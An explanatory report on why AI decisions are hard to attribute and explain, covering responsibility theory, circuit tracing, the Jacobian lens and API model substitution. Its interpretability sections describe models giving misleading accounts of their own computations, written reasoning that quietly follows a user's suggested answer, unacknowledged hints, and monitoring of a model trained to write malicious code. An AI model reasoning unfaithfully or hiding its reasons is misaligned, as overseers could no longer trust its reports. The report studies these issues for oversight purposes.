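# The black-box problem: which AI system made a decision, and why that matters for control

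## What a black box is, and the separate question of which system decided

In engineering, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot follow. The term fits most current AI. These systems usually rely on a model, a network of numbers that a computer has adjusted through training, and nobody can tell how the model reached a decision just by reading those numbers.

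A second problem is that nobody may be able to tell which network produced a bad result. This can happen when a bank or a software company sends its requests through a router, which is software that decides which of several models handles a request. It can also happen when the company buys answers from a firm that resells another firm's model, or sets several agents to work on one task. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it takes actions as well as giving answers. This problem needs a different remedy from the first. Methods for looking inside a network don't help someone who doesn't know which network to examine, and even a perfect record of which network ran doesn't explain how it works.

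### Two things called a black box

The phrase "black box" comes from the Second World War. According to Harvard Design Magazine's *Black Box*, it began in the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command, where black boxes were primitive computers that guided night raids. The historian Peter Galison traces its popularity to a radar laboratory at MIT, where engineers housed amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases. The phrase soon took on a more general meaning. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), asked his readers to imagine a sealed device from an alien source. An experimenter flips its switches, notes each change in sound or temperature, and lists the inputs and outputs in what Ashby called the protocol. With a long enough protocol, the experimenter can often predict what the device will do next.

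The list is useful for little more than prediction, though. Claude Shannon showed that indefinitely many internal arrangements of an electrical network can produce the same outward behaviour. Something similar holds for AI. We cannot determine from a model's answers how it works, or from a single answer which model gave it, since two quite different models can return the same sentence or score.

The law professor Frank Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, pointed out that "black box" can also mean a recording device, like the data monitors in planes, trains and cars. This is nearly the opposite of the engineers' meaning, because the device preserves what happened instead of hiding it. In 1954, the Australian researcher David Warren developed the first such device meant for use after an accident. An AI system can be a black box in both senses at once. Its network may be unreadable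 while the software around it keeps a full trace, which is a record of each step in a run, including who or what took the step, what it received and what it produced. Many systems have an unreadable network and no trace.

### Why weights do not read as reasons

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, so that a unit with three inputs computes

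$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3).$$

Suppose the inputs are a borrower's income, debts and years at the same address. If the whole model were this one unit, its weights would be close to reasons, since a large negative weight on debts would mean that debts count against the borrower. But a network has layers in between, and a unit in a later layer receives the outputs of many earlier units. Each of those outputs already mixes the original inputs together, so the weight on it doesn't correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise as a consideration. The weight has its value because, during training, small changes in that direction reduced the error on past examples. The same weights are also used in every decision, so no particular weight can be identified as the reason for refusing a particular person.

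Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), contrasted this with an older style of AI program, the expert system, which stores its knowledge as explicit rules that an engineer can look up and correct. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned. People have to infer its contents from its output on test patterns, and they cannot see what information is missing. Researchers have since developed methods that recover part of a network's inner structure, so the claim is weaker today than in 2004, but it still holds for the raw weights.

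Unreadable weights are only one reason why a system may be opaque. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), separated three. A firm or a state may keep its methods secret on purpose. The person affected may lack the technical skill to read code, even code that is open to everyone. And the scale and nature of the computation may defeat even an expert with full access. The distinction matters because disclosure cures only the secrecy, and training or expert help cures only the lack of skill. Pasquale, whose subject was finance and internet companies, used "opacity" to mean "remediable incomprehensibility", and for the secrecy of a credit scorer that seems right. It is less obviously right for a network that its own makers cannot follow. (Pasquale did not think disclosure was always enough either: financiers have answered transparency rules with more complex transactions.)

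A missing record doesn't fit neatly into Burrell's list. Suppose a company publishes every model it runs, and experts understand all of them perfectly. If the company's router didn't record where it sent a request, those experts still can't tell which model handled it, even though nobody has hidden anything from them.

### Four questions about one decision

When an automated decision goes wrong, people tend to ask "what happened?" as if that were one question. There are at least four.

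1. Which system produced the output? Answering this is identification: establishing the model, version or agent that the output came from.
2. Which part or step was decisive? Where a task has failed, this is failure attribution.
3. Why did the system produce that output from what it received? An answer to this is an explanation.
4. Who answers for it?

An invented case shows why understanding how a system works is a separate question from knowing which system decided. A self-employed electrician applies to a bank for a £12,000 loan and uploads a scanned tax return showing an income of £41,200. A document reader, a model that turns scanned pages into figures, misreads the income as £14,200. A risk model then estimates a 31% chance that the electrician will default, and the bank refuses the loan because its limit is 20%. A letter-writing model drafts the reply. It has no access to the workings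 of the risk model, and it generates a plausible reason for the refusal, a short credit history.

Suppose first that the bank's log contains the name and version of the risk model and the minute it ran. We then know which system produced the refusal. But the entry would look the same if the income had been correct, so we still don't know which step was decisive, what explains the refusal, or who should answer for it.

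Suppose an auditor reruns the application with the correct income, and the estimate falls to 12%. The misread tax return therefore decided the outcome. The bank pays an outside firm to read its documents, and the firm's router picks between two models without recording which one it used. Nobody can tell which model misread the page, or whether a smudge or an odd typeface caused the error, and the contract has no clause on who pays for such errors.

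We can also know why a decision was made without knowing which system made it. Suppose the risk model is a plain table of rules, and the bank is halfway through replacing an old version with a new one. Both versions refuse anyone with an income below £15,000, so we can be certain that the electrician was refused because the income on file was below that limit. We still don't know which version applied the rule, or where the wrong income figure came from. The electrician might have typed it into a form by mistake.

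Or the bank may accept, in its terms of business, that it is responsible for every lending decision it sends out. The electrician then knows whom to complain to before anyone has examined a model.

The decisive step is the hardest of the four to identify, even with good records. In the auditor's rerun, correcting the income changes the refusal to an approval, but a cut-off of 35% instead of 20% would do the same. The refusal depended on both the misread income and the cut-off. People call the misreading the fault only because they already believe that a document reader should copy figures correctly, while the bank may choose its own cut-off. The logs don't contain that standard, so someone has to supply it.

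### What control depends on

Control over an AI system consists of four abilities: to correct it, to stop or withdraw it, to contest its decisions, and to hold someone to account for them. Each ability depends mainly on a different one of the four questions, but usually on others as well.

Correcting an error depends mostly on identifying the decisive step. If the bank responds to the electrician's complaint by retraining its risk model, it changes a part that worked, and the document reader keeps swapping digits. Once engineers have found the right part, they usually also need to know something about why it failed, because a smudged scan and a badly trained model need different fixes.

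People need to know which system they are dealing with to stop or withdraw it. The bank can close its loan page without knowing this, but to withdraw one faulty version of the document reader from every lender that uses it, people need the version's name and a list of the places where it runs.

People rely on the explanation to contest a decision, so a false one can be worse than none. If the electrician believes the letter, they would naturally send the bank proof of a long credit history. The bank would then rerun the application with £14,200 still on file and refuse it again. Some laws give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and this right is most useful when the explanation is about the system that made the decision.

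Holding someone to account requires knowing who is answerable. How much it also requires the other three depends on the rule that applies. If that rule requires fault, a complainant has to show what went wrong and where.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Moral philosophers met a version of this problem well before AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they caused and what they chose. He rejected the two usual answers, that the person at the top is responsible for everything and that the group is responsible as a whole. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. *Accountability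 in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her analysis at four levels. No one person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate groups of engineers write separate modules, each program depends on other programs, and the hardware can fail as well. Machine learning adds to the problem because a product may now contain a pre-trained model that many people helped to make. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through all this as a technical challenge that people can meet, but they note that a readable model would not be enough, since it does not show who was responsible for what.

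Matthias's "responsibility gap" is a different worry. He holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the results if it behaves as the operating manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This division no longer works when a machine keeps learning in use, because neither party can predict what it will do. One of his examples is an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer did not program that behaviour and could not have foreseen it, and in Matthias's view it would be unjust to blame anyone. Where nobody is at fault, society can spread the cost through taxes or insurance, but he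 thought such cases would become too common to ignore.

How far this applies to current systems is debatable. Many models have fixed weights between versions, so the point about learning in use applies to them less directly, but the point about unpredictable behaviour still applies. Matthias also conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Other philosophers doubt that there is a single gap. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divided it into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm in advance). Still others argue that harm from AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few.

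Better records would help much more with the problem of many hands than with Matthias's gap. The philosophers Braham and van Hees call responsibility fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome, and call it a responsibility void when none of those involved is responsible for the outcome. Responsibility for the electrician's refusal looks fragmented, because the outside firm might answer for the wrong figure, and the bank for acting on it unchecked and for sending a letter with an invented reason. A good trace would let a court or an ombudsman decide who was responsible for what. If everyone had taken proper care and the document reader had failed in a way no one could foresee, the same trace would show only that nobody was to blame.

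### Control without identification

A sceptic can accept the four questions and still deny that they must be answered before anyone can exercise control. The bank can switch off its whole loan service immediately. A legislature can make whoever deploys a system liable for the harm it does, whichever component failed. Cooper and colleagues observe that people who did not directly cause a harm may still be designated as accountable because they have the means to pay, can give explanations, or hold a senior position. Liability for everyday products already works somewhat like this. In an example of Matthias's, if a candle explodes while someone is using it properly, the manufacturer becomes responsible, and the owner of the burnt house does not have to find out what was wrong with the candle. Liability of this sort may even produce the missing records, because a bank that pays for every error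 has a reason to keep traces and to avoid suppliers that don't. If the electrician contested the refusal, a loan officer could read the tax return and decide again. The electrician would then have the loan, and how the first decision was made would hardly matter.

This position seems largely correct for stopping a system in an emergency or compensating one person, but it is much weaker for repairing the system. A bank that knows only that something in the chain failed can shut down the whole chain, which also ends the sound decisions it was making for other applicants, or replace parts by guesswork. Paying the electrician does not reveal which other borrowers had their digits swapped, and other lenders that use the same document reader may never hear of the fault.

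Smith, in *Against The Black Box*, quotes Ashby's example of a literal black box, a secret, sealed bomb-sight that had become defective. Someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. A wrong guess would waste one bomb-sight, but a bank that scraps a working document reader pays for a replacement and still has the fault.

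## Tracing an answer inside one language model

Suppose the bank relied on a single model instead of a chain of suppliers, and an auditor had the model's name, version and all its weights. The auditor would know which system produced the output and could rule out another system having misread a tax return. The auditor would still have to find out why the network turned this input into that output. This is the easiest case an auditor could face, so it gives a fair idea of how much anyone can learn by examining a model's internals.

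A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, usually one with a high score, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network consists mainly of two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process the information at each position and are made of the simple units described earlier, often called neurons.

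Examining neurons one at a time explains little about how a model reached an answer, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many of them.

### A copy made of readable parts

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a way round this problem in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs of the first. Its units are called features. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the MLPs' outputs and penalises it for using many features at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the largest transcoder has 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at any one token. With so few active, a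 feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas. Researchers name a feature by reading passages in which it becomes active.

In symbols, let $x^{\ell}$ be the list of numbers that the original model holds at layer $\ell$ for one token. The features at that layer, and the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output, are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

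Each feature in $a^{\ell}$ is a weighted sum of those numbers, which JumpReLU sets to zero unless it passes a threshold. The estimate $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the sum of contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier layer.

Replacing the MLPs with the features gives a replacement model, which is a mediocre copy of the original when run by itself. With an 18-layer test model, the best version picked the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test that excluded tokens the original predicted easily. So for each prompt they study, the researchers patch the copy with the original's attention patterns and add error nodes, which supply whatever the features missed. The patched copy then produces exactly the original's output for that prompt. This match proves little, because the error nodes make up any difference by design. The copy may still work differently inside,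 like Shannon's electrical networks.

Fixing the attention patterns has a large benefit, though. The direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product, and the total input to a feature $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_{s} a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active an earlier feature $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. (Prompt tokens and error nodes add terms of the same kind.) This is close to the one-unit loan model, whose weights could pass for reasons. An auditor can list what pushed a feature up or down, and by how much. The list is valid for one prompt only.

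An attribution graph is a diagram of all these sums. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs, and each arrow is one term $a_s w_{s\to t}$. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes the graph to the nodes and arrows that contribute most to the output. With the usual settings, this cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may remain. A researcher then groups features with related meanings by hand, so a diagram small enough to fit on a page involves a good deal of human judgement.

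### How the model gets from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. Both would produce the same output, so telling them apart requires examining the inside of the network.

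The graph contains the following path.

1. The token "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, and these activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, and these activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", because it raises the scores of capital cities in general.
3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate features labelled "say Austin".
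4. The "say Austin" features raise the score of the token "Austin", which comes out on top.

Other arrows run from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

These claims describe the patched copy, so the researchers tested them by interfering with the original model while it ran. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for capitals, the "say a capital" features weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model produce words that weren't capitals. The researchers then ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. Replacing the Texas features in the Dallas prompt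 with these California features changed the answer to "Sacramento".

The Sacramento result is the most convincing of these. The auditor reran the loan application with a changed input, whereas here the researchers left the prompt alone and changed an intermediate step that appears nowhere in the text. The answer changed as it should if the model used that step. The researchers had also settled on their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

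The check is coarse, however. Ameisen and colleagues usually interfere with whole groups of features at once, try several layers, and report the layer with the largest effect. In a broader test, they compared the graph's predictions of how strongly one feature influences a later one with the effect of switching the earlier feature off, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The copy's predictions are fairly good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later.

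### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They admit that this share is hard to quantify, and it rests on their judgement of their own method. The cases they published are successes, and even in those they believe they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A quarter is a useful rate for scientists, who can try another prompt when one fails, but the electrician needs an explanation for one particular refusal.

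Some of the failures occur because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them, so it misses any computation in which the choice of where to attend is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which is the step that matters to anyone checking the decision. The researchers had to investigate further by hand to find features that respond to the correct option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

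Error nodes are another cause, because nothing leads into them and a path that reaches one stops there. When someone scrambled a request to disguise its meaning, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

A third gap is that the graph includes only active features, but an answer can also depend on an inactive one. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default until something familiar suppresses them. When the model invents an answer, it may be because those features were off when they should have been on. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters, but there are tens of millions to choose from. This is a problem for people contesting decisions, since many complaints are about something the system failed to take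 into account.

According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts an interface for exploring the graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have worked together on replicating and extending the method.

### Asking the model instead

Asking a model how it reached its answer would be much easier, but its explanation can differ from the computation it performed. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimates the total as somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using features that act like an entry in a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they yield 95. When asked to explain its answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding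 the tens.

That explanation describes a correct way to add, but not the one the model used. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those people wrote in its training data, whereas its method of adding is whatever training produced.

The false reason in the bank's letter came from a separate model, but here the same network produced both the answer and the false explanation. Knowing that an explanation came from the system that made the decision therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true.

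An explanation written after the answer can't have helped to produce it, but a model may depend on reasoning it writes before the answer, known as chain of thought, because it reads its own text back as it goes. Lindsey and colleagues found that this reasoning sometimes matched the model's internal computation and sometimes didn't. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. They then asked it for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out directly, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote down 0.8 for the cosine as though it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. In the square-root problem, a false suggestion did not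 change the result.

A loan officer who read only the written steps would have seen orderly working in both cases.

### Do reasoning models mention the hints they use?

Researchers can also test a model's written reasoning without examining the network's internals. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method that Chen and colleagues used in 2025. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours one of the options. If the hint changes the answer, the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

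Young extended the experiment to 12 models described as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Young used 300 questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The six kinds of hint included flattery of the user's opinion, clues in the question's metadata, and information that the model should not have had. The total of 41,832 runs equals one run without a hint and six with hints for each question on each model. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the hinted runs, or about 29%.

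Among those cases, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

So the low figures from 2025 don't hold for every model, and some models acknowledge hints most of the time. The exact percentages are less certain, because they depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for the flattery hints the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The experiment also tests only whether a model mentions the hint, and a model that does may still misdescribe everything else it did.

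Young also searched for keywords that signal an acknowledgement. They appeared in the reasoning text in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, the gap matters for anyone who contests a decision, because a company may show its customers only the answer.

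Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can still be useful for control. Reasoning can be an incomplete record of the computation and still be a good place to spot a model that is about to do something harmful, which may be all that a person watching for misconduct needs. This seems right, but it means the value of written reasoning depends on the model and can fall from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released in September with GPT-6 Astra, Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

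### Reading words the model has not written

If written reasoning can't bear the whole load, it would help to have a cheaper way of reading the inside than a full attribution graph. In July 2026 Anthropic published one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It starts from a simple question: if the numbers inside the model at some layer changed slightly, which words would the model become more likely to write, now or later? For layer $\ell$ they compute

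$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and the derivative measures how much a small change there shifts the final layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts separates what the list generally tends to make the model write from its effect in one particular sentence. To read the model in a new situation, researchers multiply its current numbers by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's own step for turning numbers into token scores, which gives a ranked list of words.

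For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list contains "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This repeats the Dallas experiment with a simpler tool, and this time the researchers measured a success rate on a fixed set of 50 two-step questions. These swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are not comparable with the earlier "about a quarter", which covered all sorts of prompts and measured how satisfied the researchers were.

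The lens reads only part of the information the model uses. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks depended on the passage's language, but the model used the representation that the lens can read and alter only for the first. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses a small set of representations tied to words for reports and flexible reasoning, while routine processing mostly bypasses them. The readable part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers.

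This may partly explain why a model's stated method can differ from its real one. If a routine computation never enters the part of the model that its reports draw on, the model can only produce a plausible account. The addition example came from an older model and a different method, so the connection is a guess.

The lens is attractive for control because it takes one matrix multiplication per layer and its output is in plain words. In a model with a trained tendency to write malicious code, the readout included "secretly" and "trick". But the lens names only concepts that have a single token, and some of its lists make no sense. The researchers don't claim that monitoring it would be enough to catch misbehaviour, since a habit strongly reinforced in training might run automatically and leave no sign in the readout. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models,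 includes a small reproduction of the lens on an open model.

### One model with many networks inside

Up to now "the network" has meant one thing. In many recent models it doesn't quite. A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of its MLPs with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a gate. For each token, the gate scores the experts and passes the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

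$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is what expert $i$ produces and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the gate gives it. The purpose is to save computation. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, but according to Young it uses 37 billion of them for any one token, or about 5.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B uses 5.1 billion out of 117 billion.

The gate chooses among parts of one model. Engineers often call it a router, but this report uses that word for a system that chooses between whole models. The word "expert" can also mislead, because nobody assigns the experts their subjects. Training determines what each one does, and there may not be one for tax returns or for credit.

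Suppose a model has 40 such layers and the gate in each picks 4 experts out of 64. Each token then passes through 160 expert networks, and a refusal letter of 300 tokens involves 48,000 selections. Someone with the weights can record every selection, but it may still be impossible to attribute the refusal to any one network. The output is a weighted sum of many contributions, all shaped by the attention layers, which every token shares. With a transcoder trained on the combined output of each layer, a researcher might even be able to explain the refusal in terms of income and debt without any expert appearing in the graph.

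The whole model is usually the right unit to identify, because most kinds of control hardly depend on which experts were active. The experts come as one set of weights under one version name, so a bank can withdraw the model without knowing which ones were active, and the same company is responsible for all of them. This information matters somewhat more for repair, but an engineer who switched off an expert that was active during a bad decision would also affect every other request that uses it, and would have no particular reason to think the fault lay there.

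### Several models, or a model that nobody can open

Each of the methods above works on one model at a time. An attribution graph starts from the tokens of a prompt, but in the bank's original arrangement those tokens came from another model. If the letter-writing model receives the figure £14,200 as text, its graph can lead back only as far as the token "14". To follow the error into the document reader, an auditor would have to trace that model separately and connect the two traces using an exact log of the text that passed between the models. Research on finding the faulty agent in a team of agents starts from such logs.

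It also requires the weights of both models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of popular open-weight models. Anthropic could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because it has the weights. A bank that pays to use Claude over the internet doesn't have them, so it can't build a graph or apply the lens. It can rerun a request with one fact changed, as the auditor did with the electrician's income, or ask the model for an explanation, which may not be true.

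Open weights don't help an auditor who doesn't know which model ran. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* describes the library as starting from a given model with transcoders already trained for it. Features are specific to the network they were trained on, so a graph made from the wrong model explains only the wrong model. The mistake can be hard to notice. Suppose a provider says it serves a certain open-weight model, and the auditor downloads that model, asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, gets "Austin" and traces the step through Texas. If the provider had actually served a different model that had merely memorised the sentence, the customer would also have received "Austin", and the auditor's graph would look exactly the same.

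## Which model answered behind an API or a chatbot

The provider in that example was not necessarily dishonest. Most people reach a language model through a chatbot or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the provider's computers and receive text back. The request includes a model name. The provider controls that name and can keep it the same while changing what runs behind it.

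### Several models behind one name

A provider can use a router to send easy requests to a small model instead of a large one, because the small one costs less to run. It can also keep a fallback model that takes over when the main one is overloaded or unavailable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-meant example, in which a provider moves requests from a busy version of a model to a less busy one that may have been trained differently. Even if the provider announces that it switches models, customers can't tell which one wrote a particular answer unless the provider keeps a record and shares it.

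The provider may also compress the model through quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the compressed version needs fewer chips. Its weights have different values, so it is strictly a different model, but the provider may still sell it under the original name.

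A provider can also fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) or change the software that runs it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) found that only two of nine providers disclosed any practice that would alter the answers. Together.ai mentioned quantisation, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which generally means returning the stored answer to an earlier, similar prompt instead of running a model.

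Sometimes the wrong model answers by accident. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer. When only one model was running, the program's server ignored the model name in the request.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

A large provider can make a similar mistake and take weeks to find it. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for an upcoming version of the service that could take in a million tokens at once. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic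 deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September and Amazon's Bedrock service two days later.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", meaning that a server that had handled one request usually handled the follow-ups too, so some users could fare much worse than others who typed the same things. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests also varied by seller, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

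Two other bugs made the problem harder to diagnose. One, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The other came from a change to how Claude picked tokens, and could exclude the most likely next token. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic gives several reasons for its slow diagnosis. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited when engineers could read the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, its staff didn't immediately connect them with the change made that day.

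Anthropic describes the servers as wrongly configured for these requests and doesn't say they held different weights, so the model itself may not have changed. Customers couldn't tell, because they saw one name and answers of uneven quality, as they would have if Anthropic had been secretly using a cheaper model. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders have no copy of Sonnet 4 to check this against.

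### A model sold under another firm's name

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch materials presented it as a new Cursor model and did not mention that it started from another company's model. A post in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, said people had found signs of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, in a model name that appeared in an API address.

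Cursor's executives then acknowledged that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, and the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms it. The team compared possible starting models on internal tests and chose Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights. They trained it further on a large dataset made up mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on programming tasks. This last step updated all the weights.

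Composer 2 is therefore a different model from Kimi K2.5, and customers who asked for Composer 2 got it. According to eWeek, a Cursor vice-president said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, and Moonshot's Kimi account said Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 was part of an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI. All this makes the case much milder than secret substitution.

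The missing name still matters for control. Suppose researchers find that Kimi K2.5 tends to write a certain kind of insecure code. Composer 2 might have inherited the flaw, or Cursor's training might have removed it, but a customer who doesn't know that Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5 has no reason to check. The forum poster also quotes Kimi's licence, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently, and asks why Cursor hadn't done so. Cursor's launch page, *Introducing Composer 2*, now mentions the technical report. Cursor used the same base for the next version, Composer 2.5, according to deeplearning.ai's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

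### What an outsider can test

Users identified Kimi through a stray name. Where no such clue exists, an outsider has only the answers to go on. Cai and colleagues state the null hypothesis, the assumption that the provider is honest, as

$$H_0:\; P_{actual}(y \mid x) = P_{spec}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all prompts } x.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the model the provider names gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the same probability for whatever the provider really runs. The hypothesis is about probabilities because a model usually gives different answers to the same prompt. An auditor collects answers and rejects $H_0$ if they would be very unlikely under it.

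A good test rarely flags an honest provider (a low false-alarm rate) and usually flags one that substitutes a different model (high power). A provider may pass only because the test has little power.

Asking a model to identify itself is easy but unreliable. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models 500 times each. The models usually gave their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but when asked directly about their size or compression, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The researchers then gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a hidden instruction saying that they were LLaMA, made by Meta. The models then identified themselves correctly much less often, though a few answers contradicted the instruction. A model's answer depends on its training and its instructions, and either can be wrong. A dishonest provider could also detect the question and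 send it to the genuine model, while using a cheaper one for everything else.

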